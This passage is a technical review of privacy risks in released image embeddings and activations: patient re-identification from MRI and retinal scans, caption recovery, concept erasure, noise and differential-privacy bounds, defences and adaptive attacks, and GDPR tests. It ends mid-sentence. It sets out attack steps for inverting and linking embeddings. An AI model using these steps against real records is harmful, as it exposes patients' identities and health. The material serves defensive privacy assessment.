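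Bajar and colleagues also calculated a linkability score, which depends much less on the number of candidates. It measures how well similarity scores distinguish pairs of scans of the same person from pairs of scans of different people. For each same-person pair, they take the probability that a pair with that similarity score comes from one person, minus the probability that it comes from two, and count negative results as zero. They then average the results. If 80% of pairs with a certain similarity score came from the same person, a same-person pair with that score would contribute 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 to the average. AnatCL scored 0.93 on OASIS-2 and 0.97 on MIRIAD, while SAM-Med3D scored 0.26 and 0.51.

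An attacker can also reduce the number of candidates before matching. Knowing which hospital released the record, and when, could rule out most people, and an accurate estimate of the person's sex would rule out about half of the rest.

### Recognising the person or the photograph

Researchers disagreed about what such matches show before the brain MRI study. In 2025 Giacomo Nebbia and colleagues reported that one could use embeddings from medical encoders to find other images of the same patient. According to Bajar and colleagues, Nebbia's team studied photographs of the retina, cross-sectional eye scans and chest X-rays, and also found that the embeddings revealed demographic attributes. Nebbia's team didn't specify what an attacker would have access to.

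In 2026 Justin Engelmann and colleagues replied that near-identical images explained the apparent re-identification. A clinic may photograph the same eye several times during one visit, and these photographs share framing and lighting as well as the patient's anatomy, so a simple comparison of pixels might match them. Such a match would be little evidence that an attacker could identify the patient if their only photograph came from another clinic or another year.

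*Robust retinal identity matching for patient identity verification and retrieval* (Vargas Quiros, Bontempi and colleagues, 2026) adds details about the study by Nebbia's team, in which the top result was the right patient in 82.3% of searches of retinal photographs. The team used a model adapted for this kind of search. The test set covered only about 180 patients, with an average of 21.7 images each, so near-duplicates could have had a large effect on the result.

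Vargas Quiros and colleagues trained their own encoder, mainly to help hospitals find misfiled images. They used 227,004 photographs of 21,851 eyes, ArcFace's training method, and a penalty that pulls photographs of the same eye together and pushes different eyes apart. They then searched for the correct eye among earlier photographs of thousands of eyes, with and without near-duplicates, which they defined as images of the same part of the retina taken with the same camera during one visit.

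| Collection | Eyes to choose from, on average | Correct with near-duplicates | Correct without near-duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotterdam Study | about 4,400 | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| UK Biobank | about 4,300 | 97.5% | 97.2% |
| AREDS | about 8,500 | 98.3% | 97.6% |

If each patient were always photographed with the same camera, a search could also succeed by matching the camera instead of the eye. To check this, Vargas Quiros and colleagues limited one Rotterdam search to photographs from the same type of camera as the query, and it still succeeded 99.3% of the time. Poor image quality mattered more. In UK Biobank, the success rate was 99.9% for the better half of the photographs and 93.5% for the worse half.

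These results show that retinas are distinctive enough to identify people among thousands. They don't refute Engelmann's objection to the earlier study, because this encoder, unlike most, was trained to recognise individual eyes.

The brain MRI study is better evidence about ordinary encoders. Bajar and colleagues removed 185 same-session repeat scans from MIRIAD. The OASIS-2 sessions were at least a year apart, so near-identical images can't explain AnatCL's 92.1% linkage rate on that dataset. But the study doesn't separately test matching scans from different machines, which an attacker with scans from another clinic might have to do.

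### Recovering what a picture shows

An embedding may also reveal the contents of a picture, such as a hospital bed or a child on a beach. The attack in *Semantic Leakage from Image Embeddings* can recover some of this without access to the victim's encoder. The attacker does need some pictures for which they have the victim's embeddings:

1. Reduce the captions of public photographs to short tags, such as "man riding horse" or "red car".
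2. Train a search tool that finds suitable tags for an embedding from the attacker's own encoder.
3. Use the known pairs to convert the victim's embeddings to the attacker's format, by the same least-squares method as ALGEN.
4. Find the best tags for each converted embedding and have a language model turn them into a caption.

The researchers tested embeddings from CLIP and from models by Google, Cohere and Nomic on 500 photographs of everyday scenes. They scored the retrieved tags with F1, which combines the share of retrieved tags that are correct with the share of correct tags retrieved, and has a maximum of 1. F1 was below 0.25 when only exact matches counted, even with 10,000 known pairs, and rose to as much as 0.8 when closely related tags also counted. The 0.8 score measured agreement with the tags that the attacker's own encoder would have produced from the original picture. Scores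 against the picture's true tags were much lower.

With 10,000 pairs, the generated captions had a Rouge-L score of nearly 50 out of 100 against reference captions that a language model wrote from the correct tags. Scores against human captions were lower. With a single known pair, the score against the references was still above 20. The researchers conclude that one leaked pair is enough to make embeddings vulnerable, but that score is weak evidence because captions of different scenes often share words. For example, "a man riding a bike on a street" and "a man walking a dog on a street" score 75 against each other.

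A second version of the attack generated a rough picture from each converted embedding and gave it to a multimodal model, sometimes along with the tags and caption. The model's descriptions of the overall scene were close to those it gave for the original photographs, with F1 between about 0.75 and 0.88. Its descriptions of how objects were related were much less reliable, with two of the three models tested sometimes scoring below 0.1. The tags alone were also enough to infer many objects and scenes. An attacker could therefore learn that a photograph shows a hospital ward without learning who was there or what they were doing.

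### Erasing one sensitive fact

A publisher could try to remove a sensitive attribute from the embeddings before release, a method called concept erasure. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, tested it on chest X-rays from a New Zealand hospital. In their scenario, a hospital shares embeddings so that others can detect pneumothorax (collapsed lung), but wants to hide whether the patient had a chest tube, which reveals past treatment.

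Of the 19,237 X-rays, 3,196 show a collapsed lung and 1,423 show a chest tube, with 1,253 showing both. A tube is visible in 39% of the X-rays with a collapsed lung and in only 1% of the others. Anyone who knows the diagnosis can already make a good guess about the tube, and erasure can't prevent this. He, Li and colleagues therefore measured how much the embeddings reveal about the tube among patients with the same diagnosis.

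They first used LEACE, a standard erasure method that changes the embeddings as little as possible while making their average the same for X-rays with and without a tube. On the data used to set up LEACE, no weighted sum of the embedding's entries can predict whether a tube is present better than a constant guess. A neural network may still succeed, because groups with equal averages can differ in other ways. For example, an entry could be 0 for every X-ray without a tube and −1 or 1, equally often, for X-rays with one. Both averages would be 0, but the entry would still show exactly which X-rays have a tube.

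LEACE also conflicts with the purpose of the release. Suppose a weighted sum of the entries averages 1 for X-rays with a collapsed lung and 0 for the rest, whether or not there is a tube. A collapsed lung appears in 88% of the X-rays with a tube and 11% of those without, so the sum would average 0.88 for the first group and 0.11 for the second. LEACE requires these averages to be equal. After LEACE, any weighted sum that still detects a collapsed lung must therefore give different average scores to patients with and without a tube who have the same diagnosis.

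He, Li and colleagues propose a variant, TC-LEACE, which equalises the averages separately within each diagnosis. They tested both methods on embeddings from RAD-DINO, an encoder trained on chest X-rays. The attacker knew the tube status of some patients in the release, as a participating hospital would for its own patients, and trained classifiers on those patients. The table gives AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

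| What the classifier predicts | Original embeddings | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest tube, diagnosis unknown | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Chest tube, among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Collapsed lung, using a weighted sum | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, using a small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

After LEACE, the embeddings still revealed a good deal about the tube among patients with the same diagnosis, although two common checks suggested that they were safe. A weighted-sum classifier tested on the data used to set up LEACE had an AUC of exactly 0.5, which the method guarantees. The attack without the diagnosis reached 0.804, less than the 0.886 achievable from the diagnosis alone. TC-LEACE left about as much information about the tube among patients with the same diagnosis, but did far less damage to the weighted-sum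 classifier for collapsed lung.

An older method, which subtracts the part of each embedding that the sensitive attribute predicts, made the leak worse. It raised the neural network's AUC for predicting the presence of a chest tube within each diagnosis by 0.066 to 0.142 over the original embeddings, depending on the encoder.

The hospital test covers only one pair of facts, and each round had just 34 X-rays with a tube but no collapsed lung. He, Li and colleagues also tested 85 pairs of attributes in CelebA, such as smiling and high cheekbones, with four general-purpose encoders. LEACE left 91.5% to 97.3% of the leakage that remained after accounting for the related attribute. TC-LEACE's advantage for useful predictions appeared mainly when the two attributes were strongly related, and across all 85 pairs it did not pass the statistical test the researchers set in advance.

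They didn't test whether erasure prevents linkage. LEACE removes at most one direction from a 768-number embedding, and TC-LEACE removes at most two, so an attacker could probably still match the altered embeddings to other scans of the same person. The attacker might first need to apply the same change to the embeddings of those other scans.

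## Protecting a record before release

A publisher can make a record less revealing before sharing it by removing numbers, adding noise or retraining the encoder. Each change also makes the record less useful to legitimate users. Unlike concept erasure, which targets one chosen attribute, the methods below are meant to hide the whole image.

### Releasing fewer or coarser numbers

The simplest option is to release a later layer, or one pooled vector instead of every patch token. This needs no retraining, and a late layer is often as good as an early one for naming what a picture shows. A pooled vector is of little use for tasks that depend on location, such as outlining a tumour. In split inference, releasing a later layer requires more computation on the phone. Pooling does little to prevent linkage, since Bajar and colleagues matched brain-scan embeddings to patients when each embedding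 was a single vector.

A publisher can also compress each vector to fewer numbers. Hwang, Li and Maeng (2026), in *Spectrum-Aware Bounds on Invertibility for Privacy-Enhancing Instance Encoding*, calculated how much protection this gives when the encoder adds no noise. The attacker has to guess whatever the record doesn't depend on, such as the difference between two pixels when the record contains only their sum. If the two pixels vary independently with variance v, the attacker's average squared error per pixel is at least v/2, half the error of someone without the record. In photographs, neighbouring pixels are usually alike, so the protection is weaker.

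No attack in Hwang and colleagues' tests did better than their bound. For real networks, though, they counted a direction as lost if its signal was below one ten-thousandth of the strongest, so an attacker with unrounded activations might still recover some information from that direction.

Coarser rounding and sparsifying (keeping only the largest activations) shrink a record far more than they protect privacy. Hoefler, Mueller and Samek (2026) trained decoders on activations from an early-to-middle layer of ResNet-18 in *A Privacy Study of Sparse Collaborative Inference*. On small photographs of objects, rounding the activations from 16 bits to 4 lowered the reconstructions' similarity to the originals (SSIM) only from 0.559 to 0.538, while the network's accuracy fell from 53% to about 45%.

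They then kept only the largest 5% of the activations for photographs of faces. To find out where the remaining information was, they separated the values of these activations from their positions. A face recogniser compared each reconstruction with photographs of 211 people, so random guessing would pick the right person about 0.5% of the time.

| What the attacker receives | Network's accuracy | SSIM | Right person ranked first |
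|---|---|---|---|
| All activations | 75.0% | 0.840 | 38.4% |
| Largest 5% | 74.0% | 0.754 | 24.9% |
| Positions of the largest 5%, without values | 63.0% | 0.751 | 24.5% |
| Values of the largest 5%, at random positions | 20.0% | 0.290 | 1.1% |

The positions alone revealed almost as much as the positions and values together. In a feature map, a list of positions is a rough sketch of the face. The decoder's training data may have included other photographs of the same people, but the positions still identified 20.8% when the decoder was trained only on strangers.

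### How noise limits an estimate

Suppose a record contains one number, 2x plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.4, where x is a pixel's value. Dividing the number by 2 gives an estimate of x with a standard error of 0.2. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many draws of the noise would approach x.

Fisher information measures how strongly a release responds to x compared with the noise. For f(x) plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, it is

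I = (f′(x)/σ)²,

which here is (2/0.4)² = 25. By the Cramér–Rao bound, a standard result in statistics, no unbiased estimate can have a variance below 1/I. Since 1/25 = 0.04, the standard error can't be below 0.2, and no unbiased method improves on dividing by 2.

Information from independent releases adds up. Sixteen releases of the same pixel, each with fresh noise, give a total information of 16 × 25 = 400, which lowers the smallest possible standard error to 0.05. A publisher should therefore draw the noise once and store the result instead of adding new noise for every download. Redundant units in a single record help the attacker in the same way.

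For a whole picture with d pixel values, let J be the table of rates at which each activation changes with each pixel value. The information is then the matrix JᵀJ/σ². An unbiased attack has an average squared error per pixel value of at least d divided by the sum of this matrix's diagonal entries.

### Attackers who know what pictures look like

An attacker with an image prior can do better than this bound. Suppose the pixel averages 0.5 in photographs of this kind, with a standard deviation of 0.1. An attacker who ignores the record and always guesses 0.5 has a typical error of 0.1, half the minimum given by the bound. This is possible because the simple form of the Cramér–Rao bound applies only to unbiased estimates, and a guess that stays the same whatever the true value is biased.

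*Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in Private (Deep) Learning* (Guo, Karrer and colleagues, 2022) uses a version of the bound that allows for biased estimates. It adds the squared bias to a variance term, which shrinks as the estimate responds less to the true value. For an attacker who always answers 0.5, the variance term is zero and the formula returns that attacker's own error. The formula therefore sets no minimum error that applies to every attacker.

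Maeng, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Bounding the Invertibility of Privacy-preserving Instance Encoding using Fisher Information*, solved this with the van Trees inequality, which treats the prior as additional information. For one pixel, the squared error averaged over many photographs is at least

1 / (I + K),

where K measures how tightly the prior constrains the pixel. If the pixel's values follow a bell curve, K is 1 divided by their variance, or 100 in this example. The minimum is then 1/125 = 0.008, a typical error of about 0.09. An attacker can reach it by giving the prior's 0.5 four times as much weight as the estimate from the record.

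Nobody has an exact formula for K for real photographs, so Maeng and colleagues estimated it with a neural network, after adding noise to the images to make the estimate stable. When they added very little noise to CIFAR-10 images, an attack's reconstruction error fell below the calculated minimum. If an estimate of K understates what attackers can know, images will seem safer than they are. Even a correct minimum applies only to the average error, so particular images may be easier to recover.

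Hwang and colleagues' newer bound is better when a record preserves some parts of a picture much more clearly than others. Suppose a record holds 100 units of information about one pixel and 1 unit about another, and the attacker has no prior. Maeng and colleagues' formula pools the information first and gives a minimum average error of 2/101, or about 0.02. Hwang and colleagues calculate a minimum for each pixel, 0.01 and 1, and average the two to get 0.505. They also derived a bound on LPIPS, but it was much looser and hardly changed as they compressed the record further.

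### What noise costs

Maeng and colleagues added noise to activations from a ResNet-18 that normally labels 92.7% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. They added enough noise that any unbiased attack would have a mean squared error of at least 10. At that level, an attacker should learn little from the record beyond what they already knew.

| Noise added after | Accuracy with noise alone | Accuracy after adapting the network |
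|---|---|---|
| First convolutional layer | 10.7% | 74.4% |
| Block 4 | 22.1% | 91.4% |
| Block 6 | 78.5% | 92.4% |

Guessing would score 10%. To adapt the network, the researchers trained it with similar noise, passed the activations through a narrow layer, and penalised weak signals. Adaptation made most of the difference, but it requires control over the encoder, so only the middle column applies to a record already computed with an ordinary public encoder.

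They also tested a setup close to publishing a record for others to train on. They used the early layers of a network trained on CIFAR-100, a related public collection, to encode the CIFAR-10 training pictures with noise. A classifier trained on the noisy activations reached 80.2% accuracy at the same noise level, and 70.3% when they raised the minimum error tenfold.

### Differential privacy for a released vector

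Noise can also provide differential privacy. For individual vectors the relevant form is local differential privacy, in which each owner adds noise before sharing anything. Let M be the encoder together with the noise. As *Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks* (2026) explains, the outputs must be nearly indistinguishable for any two inputs, however different. For all images x and x′ and every set O of possible outputs,

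P(M(x) ∈ O) ≤ e^ε · P(M(x′) ∈ O).

With ε = 1, a given output can be at most 2.7 times as likely for one scan as for another. If half of all scans show a tumour, neither a doctor nor an attacker can be more than 73% accurate in judging from one released vector whether a scan shows one. With ε = 5 the limit rises to 99.3%, which allows a useful diagnosis but also lets someone tell two patients apart almost every time. If a person has several scans in the record, the ε values for those scans add up.

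Hwang and colleagues cite a 2020 proof that this kind of encoding can't be both strongly indistinguishable and useful. A weaker guarantee, metric differential privacy, requires similar images to have closely similar outputs, but allows the outputs to differ more as the images do. The publisher must then decide what "similar" means, and distances between embeddings seldom have a clear meaning for the people in the pictures.

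*Jacobian-Guided Anisotropic Noise Reshaping for Enhancing Representation Utility under Local Differential Privacy* (2026) sets out the conditions that must hold for the guarantee to cover the image as well as the vector. The encoder must be public and fixed before it processes any private image, it must run on the owner's device, and neither the image nor the noise-free vector may leave that device.

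### Why private training doesn't protect later activations

Developers more often apply differential privacy to training. In the usual method, DP-SGD, a trusted organisation collects the images and adds noise to every training step. The noise protects the weights but not the activations that the network computes from private images, as in Gawron and Stubbings's split-learning test.

At best, private training makes an encoder's weights reveal nothing about a hospital's scans, as if the encoder had never trained on them. But if the hospital then passes those scans through the finished network, an attacker can still rebuild them from the recorded activations. DRAG can rebuild pictures from the activations of CLIP and DINOv2 whether or not the encoders trained on those pictures.

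Bounds on reconstruction from private training have the same limited scope. For a value between 0 and 100, such as a person's age, Guo, Karrer and colleagues calculate that an unbiased attack on the weights has a standard error of at least about 20 when ε = 2 under a variant called Rényi differential privacy. *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features* (Bourne and Allison, 2026) extends such guarantees to attackers who know the distribution of the images, every other training image and all the intermediate weights. It combines a cap on how many bits training reveals about an image with an estimate of how unpredictable the image was beforehand. This could help a publisher decide whether to release checkpoints from DP-SGD, but it doesn't cover activations saved alongside them.

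### Publishing only averages

A publisher can release averages over many images and withhold the individual rows. Averages can show how one hospital's scans differ from another's, but they can't support image search or training on single images.

Averages can still expose a person if someone can compare two that differ only by that person's scan. Suppose a publisher releases a unit's average activation over 99 scans, which is 0.40, and later releases an average of 0.41 that includes one more scan. The new scan's activation is 100 × 0.41 − 99 × 0.40 = 1.4. Repeating this for every unit gives the person's complete activation vector, which an attacker can then try to invert.

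Differential privacy requires much less noise for an average than for individual rows. If the publisher first shrinks any vector longer than C to length C, replacing one person's vector can move a single row by up to 2C but an average over n people by only 2C/n. An average over 10,000 people therefore needs only one ten-thousandth as much noise for the same ε. The publisher still has to account for every average released from the same people, because each one weakens the overall guarantee.

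### Training an encoder to resist inversion

In adversarial training, the encoder learns its normal task while competing with a decoder trained to rebuild the input. A weight, λ, sets how much accuracy the encoder gives up to make the decoder fail. *Position Matters* (2026) notes that this training can take a lot of computation or be unstable.

In 2022 Yang, Li and colleagues, in *Measuring Data Reconstruction Defenses in Collaborative Inference Systems*, compared adversarial training with added noise and with dropout, which sets randomly chosen activations to zero. They then attacked all three with a method designed to undo the defence:

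1. Train a "shadow" network, without any defence, on pictures similar to the private ones.
2. Send the same pictures through the defended encoder and the shadow network.
3. Train a "distiller" to turn the defended activations into the shadow network's clean ones.
4. Train a decoder, together with the distiller, to turn the result into pictures.

The table shows the strongest setting of each defence for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10. "Old" is the SSIM from an ordinary decoder and "new" is the SSIM from the four-step attack.

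| Defence | Block 1: accuracy | Old | New | Block 3: accuracy | Old | New |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.942 | – | – | 0.397 | – |
| Adversarial training | 76.5% | 0.309 | 0.490 | 77.3% | 0.143 | 0.166 |
| Noise | 82.3% | 0.723 | 0.839 | 84.9% | 0.130 | 0.149 |
| Dropout | 79.9% | 0.537 | 0.653 | 84.6% | 0.132 | 0.167 |

For activations recorded after the first block, adversarial training protected the pictures best but reduced accuracy the most, and the new attack still recovered a good part of what the defence had hidden. After the third block, noise and dropout gave about the same protection as adversarial training and left accuracy over 7 percentage points higher. Yang and colleagues recommend applying a defence and recording from a deep layer, ideally one past the first fully connected layer.

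The new attack could use a shadow network with a different design from the encoder's, so keeping the encoder's design secret would have helped little. The attack's decoder had no pretrained image generator, and attackers now have much stronger priors.

### Tests against GAN and diffusion attacks

Later tests cover three more defences. NoPeek trains the encoder to make its activations less statistically dependent on the input. DISCO trains a second network to choose which channels to remove for each image. Siamese Defense trains a pair of identical networks to produce features that are hard to invert.

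*Revisiting the Privacy Risks of Split Inference* tested all three defences against PFO, its GAN-based attack, at the early split of a ResNet-18. The reconstructions had a PSNR of 33.1 decibels without a defence, 31.2 with DISCO, 29.1 with Siamese Defense and 22.4 with NoPeek. DISCO removed only a tenth of the channels in this test, so a stronger setting might have protected the images better.

Lei and colleagues used stronger settings when they tested DRAG on the last layer of CLIP-ViT-B/16. Lower LPIPS and higher multi-scale SSIM are better for the attacker.

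| Defence | LPIPS | Multi-scale SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.186 | 0.674 |
| DISCO, removing half the channels | 0.745 | 0.079 |
| Same, with an attack adapted to DISCO | 0.378 | 0.456 |
| NoPeek, strongest setting | 0.384 | 0.447 |

The DISCO defence appeared to defeat the DRAG attack until researchers adapted the attack to leave the channels DISCO had removed out of its comparison. An attacker could recognise those channels by their unusually small values. Other defences tested only against attacks designed for undefended encoders may fail in the same way.

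Another simple defence, for a vision transformer, is to shuffle the patch tokens and perhaps discard some. Classification often doesn't depend on their order, and according to *Position Matters*, shuffling can work without retraining the encoder. But tokens keep traces of their original positions. Lei and colleagues trained a small classifier that placed 21.4% of CLIP's tokens in exactly the right spot, compared with about 0.5% by guessing, and its errors were usually small. After they used it to reorder the tokens, DRAG's pictures were worse than without shuffling, but some still showed the main features of the originals. Shuffling also makes the record less useful for studying where things appear in a picture.

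### Attacking one's own record

These results suggest a test that a publisher can run on the finished record, with every defence in place:

1. Set aside some of the private photographs, including unusual ones, and assume that the attacker knows the encoder and the defence. If the encoder is public, the attacker probably will.
2. Train a strong decoder on public pictures processed in exactly the same way as the record. The method that Ren and colleagues propose needs only query access and fewer than 4,096 pairs. It first converts the activations to a form that an image generator can use, then refines the result.
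3. Run a white-box search such as DRAG as well, and adapt both attacks to the defence. Hoefler and colleagues' white-box search reached an SSIM of only 0.076 from the positions of face activations, where their decoder reached 0.751, so a publisher who tried only the search would have thought the record safe.
4. Give the decoder another person's row and compare the results. If the reconstruction from the correct row is no closer to the real photograph, the apparent likeness comes from the prior.
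5. Have people and several independent face recognisers judge the reconstructions, and look at the worst cases as well as the average.
6. Test linkage separately. Encode other photographs of the same people, preferably from another day and another camera, apply the same defence, and count how often the closest match is the right person. Include as many strangers as a real attacker would have to search through.

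If the attacks succeed, the publisher can release activations from a deeper layer instead, add noise or release only averages, and then repeat the test. If they fail, the publisher knows only that these particular attacks don't work. A better decoder could still succeed later, and nobody can recall copies of the record once it is released.

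## Why the risk is often judged unlikely, and when that judgement holds

A publisher who believes that the risk is small has little reason to attack their own record before releasing it. Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues (2020) expressed this belief about medical text in *Exploring the Privacy-Preserving Properties of Word Embeddings*. They studied embeddings trained on 400,000 doctors' notes and concluded that publishing such embeddings carries a "small, but nontrivial, risk" to patients.

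A word embedding is a vector that a model learns for a word from the words that often appear near it. Before sharing notes, hospitals usually run software that removes names, but it misses some. To imitate this, Abdalla and colleagues deleted 99% of the names and trained embeddings on the result. They then matched first names to surnames using the distances between their vectors, and recovered up to 68.5% of the full names that remained. They estimate that an attacker could find the full names of up to 0.6% of all patients and connect at most 0.02% to 0.15% of patients with a diagnosis.

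These percentages are low mainly because the software had already removed nearly all the names. An activation record has a row for every image, and no earlier step has removed 99% of the patients. In addition, word embeddings are weights, so each one combines information from every note containing the word, whereas an image embedding describes a single image. The estimate therefore doesn't apply to images.

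Other publishers don't mention the risk. *Generalized Image Embeddings for the MIMIC Chest X-Ray dataset* (Sellergren, Kiraly and colleagues, 2023) is a release of hospital X-ray embeddings with a two-sentence ethics statement. The statement says that the embeddings come from an existing dataset and that the service that computed them keeps no copies. It doesn't discuss inversion or re-identification, so we can't tell whether the team considered these risks and dismissed them.

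The way people release data suggests five reasons for thinking the risk small, whether or not publishers have written them down:

- people seldom publish activations computed on private images;
- they publish weights and datasets far more often;
- an attacker needs the encoder and similar images;
- many of the recorded images are already public;
- publishers can restrict access.

### Rare releases and safe releases

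Discussions of what to release rarely mention activations. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) lists the parts of a generative AI system that a developer might share. The list includes weights, training data, test results, code and measurements logged during training, but not activations. This fits the view that activations are rarely released, although the X-ray embeddings show that large releases exist.

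Rarity lowers the risk for the public as a whole, but not for the people in a record that somebody does publish. The chance that an attacker exposes a randomly chosen person is

P(exposed) = P(released) × P(exposed, given release).

Suppose one hospital in a thousand publishes embeddings of its scans, and an attacker can identify half the patients in that release. If all the hospitals are the same size, the average patient's risk is 1 in 2,000, but the risk for patients of the hospital that publishes is 1 in 2. A hospital deciding whether to publish should use the 1 in 2 figure, because the average includes patients whose hospitals don't publish.

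An absence of known attacks is weak evidence of safety if few records of private images are available, because attackers have had few opportunities. Abdalla and colleagues make a related point about clinical text, where the small risk from each release adds up as more hospitals publish embeddings.

### Easier targets

An attacker who wants photographs of people, and doesn't care who is in them, has little reason to start with activations, because public photo collections are easier to use. But an attacker interested in a particular hospital's patients can't substitute a different dataset, and the hospital's published weights would usually reveal less than recorded activations with a row for every patient.

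Released weights can even increase the danger, because anyone who downloads a public encoder can use it to attack the records computed with it.

The comparison is reassuring when the more revealing data covers the same people and is available to the same users. A researcher who already has a patient's X-ray learns almost nothing new from an embedding of it.

### What the attacker needs

The case for judging the risk unlikely is strongest when the publisher trained the encoder privately and allows no queries to it, and when the attacker has no matching pairs of images and activations and no other pictures of the people in the record. No published experiment appears to have recovered a private photograph under those conditions.

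The argument that the risk is unlikely is weak for activations recorded from CLIP or DINOv2, because the attacker can download the encoder. The attacker can also easily find similar images for common subjects, including faces and chest X-rays.

Linkage requires the attacker to have another scan of the same patient. Few members of the public have such scans, but other hospitals, insurers and employers may. The risk therefore depends on who receives the record as well as how well an attack works in the laboratory.

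### Images that are already public

If both the photographs and the encoder are public, anyone can run the encoder and produce the record themselves. Publishing the record saves them some computation but gives them no new information about the people in the photographs. This is true even if an attacker can rebuild every picture perfectly from the record.

The judgement that the risk is unlikely does not always hold. A website may take down a photograph at the request of the person in it, but others can still rebuild it from old activation files. A collection described as public may contain a few private pictures, which the publisher should remove before computing the activation record. If the encoder is private, a detailed enough record could help an attacker recover its weights, which might in turn reveal something about its private training images.

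### Restricting access

Restricting access reduces the number of people who could attack the record. Suppose each user independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of misusing or leaking it. The chance that at least one does so is 2% with 20 users and 86% with 2,000. However, restricting access does not limit what each user can recover from the record.

Solaiman considers restrictions on downloads a useful barrier but "unreliable as a technical mechanism", because the publisher can't fully monitor whether users share files or login details. In one of her examples, Stability AI planned to offer access to its image generator Stable Diffusion on its own servers before releasing the weights, but the weights leaked after 12 days.

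Hosting gives the publisher more control than approved downloads do. A hospital could keep the embeddings on its own computers and let researchers train classifiers there. It could then withdraw a user's access and check what leaves the system, though the classifiers might still reveal some of the embeddings.

### The chest X-ray embeddings on PhysioNet

MIMIC-CXR, a collection in the medical research data repository PhysioNet, contains over 370,000 chest X-rays from more than 227,000 examinations at a Boston hospital, along with the radiologists' reports. Its curators removed patients' identifying details before sharing the data.

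Sellergren and colleagues ran these X-rays through CXR Foundation, an encoder that Google trained on 821,544 chest X-rays from India and the US. The encoder learned to separate normal X-rays from abnormal ones. For each image, the release contains 4,096 numbers in a file labelled with the image's ID. The team wanted to let other researchers train classifiers without expensive hardware.

Each vector takes about 16 kilobytes at 32 bits per number, so the whole collection needs only about 6 gigabytes. This makes the embeddings convenient for research and easy to copy.

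Only registered users who have completed training and signed a data use agreement can download the embedding files, and the X-rays are available on similar terms. An approved user who wanted to see a patient's X-ray could therefore look up the image ID in MIMIC-CXR instead of trying to invert the embedding. The embeddings add very little risk from such a user, so it is reasonable to judge the release safe in that case.

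This conclusion holds only if everyone who has the embeddings can also get the X-rays. If someone leaked the embeddings without the images, an outsider with a named patient's X-ray from another hospital could apply for access to CXR Foundation, compute the X-ray's embedding and look for a close match in the leaked file. Packhäuser and colleagues showed that chest X-rays contain enough anatomical detail to recognise patients, but they used an encoder trained for that purpose. It is unclear how well CXR Foundation's embeddings would identify patients, so the hospital would need to test this.

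A correct match could reveal something new about the patient. The encoder places X-rays with similar abnormalities close together, so an attacker could train a classifier to estimate what was wrong with the patient on the day of the matched X-ray. If the attacker later gained access to MIMIC, they could also use the image ID to find the full report.

An outsider might instead train a decoder using CXR Foundation and public chest X-rays, then try to rebuild the hospital's X-rays. But each record is a single vector, and the encoder learned to separate normal from abnormal images, so the rebuilt X-ray might show a typical chest with the right disease instead of the patient's own ribs.

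### Activations for studying a network

A research group might run 10,000 ImageNet photographs through DINOv2-B to find out what the encoder's units respond to, then publish the patch tokens from all 12 layers. Each photograph would yield about 2.4 million numbers (12 layers × 256 tokens × 768 values per token), over 500 times as many as in one of the X-ray embeddings.

This release exposes almost nothing, because anyone can get the photographs. Technically, it is still about the most revealing kind of record, since the encoder is public and the record includes early layers, from which attackers have made very close copies of photographs.

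The X-ray embeddings and the ImageNet activations are both low-risk, the first because everyone with access to the embeddings can also access the X-rays, and the second because the ImageNet images are already public.

### Changing one fact

Suppose PhysioNet offered the X-ray embeddings as an open download but kept the X-rays restricted. The embeddings would be the same, but people who couldn't get the X-rays would now have data computed from them. The publisher would need evidence that these people couldn't link or invert the vectors.

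Suppose the research group replaced the ImageNet photographs with a hospital's unpublished photographs of patients' skin. The activations would be just as useful for studying the network, but anyone could download DINOv2-B and run a white-box search for the photographs. Some of the photographs might show a face, a tattoo or an unusual birthmark.

| Who can get the source images | Who can get the record | Who could learn something new |
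|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Everyone | Nobody, if the encoder is also public |
| Approved users | The same approved users | Hardly anyone, unless the record leaks |
| Approved users | Everyone | Outsiders with the means to attack it |
| Only the hospital | Approved users | Approved users with the means to attack it |
| Only the hospital | Everyone | Anyone with the means to attack it |

In the last three cases, the publisher can't justify the release by pointing to the source images, and has to rely instead on the record being hard to attack or on controls over the people who receive it. Noise, pooling and similar protections can make these releases safer, but the publisher needs to test them.

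### The European legal test

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, defines personal data as information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Data outside this definition is anonymous, and the GDPR doesn't apply to it. Whether a person is identifiable depends on the "means reasonably likely to be used" to identify them, by whoever holds the data or by someone else.

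The Irish regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which helps national regulators apply the GDPR consistently, whether a trained AI model always counts as anonymous. The EDPB answered no in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), because a model's weights can retain personal data from its training set. A model is anonymous only if the chance of extracting such data from it, directly or through queries, is insignificant. Regulators have to judge this case by case.

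The EDPB's opinion covers models, not activation records, but two of its points are relevant to both. It says that information can relate to a person even when its format hides the connection and only software can read it. It also says that models usually don't contain separate entries that someone could isolate or link. A file with one vector per patient does contain such entries, so its publisher would probably find it harder to show that the data is anonymous than the publisher of a model would.

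In EDPS v SRB, a later case between the European Data Protection Supervisor and the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU's Court of Justice accepted that the same data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another. The SRB, an EU body that deals with failing banks, had argued that it didn't need to tell people about a recipient who couldn't identify them. The court rejected this because the duty to inform people arises when an organisation collects their data, and the data was personal for the SRB at that time. The law firm William Fry adds that data may become personal again if the holder shares it with someone who can reasonably identify the people in it.

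A European hospital that shares embeddings should therefore not assume that its duties end because the recipient can't identify patients. If the hospital still has the named scans, the embeddings remain personal data for the hospital.

### When a means is reasonably likely

The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (July 2026) define identifying someone as distinguishing them from others in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently, even without a name. Under the guidelines, a means of identification may fall outside the test if it is impossible in practice, would take disproportionate time, cost and labour, or is prohibited by law. The chance of identification must be insignificant, but it doesn't have to be zero.

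Several common arguments for publishing carry limited weight under this test:

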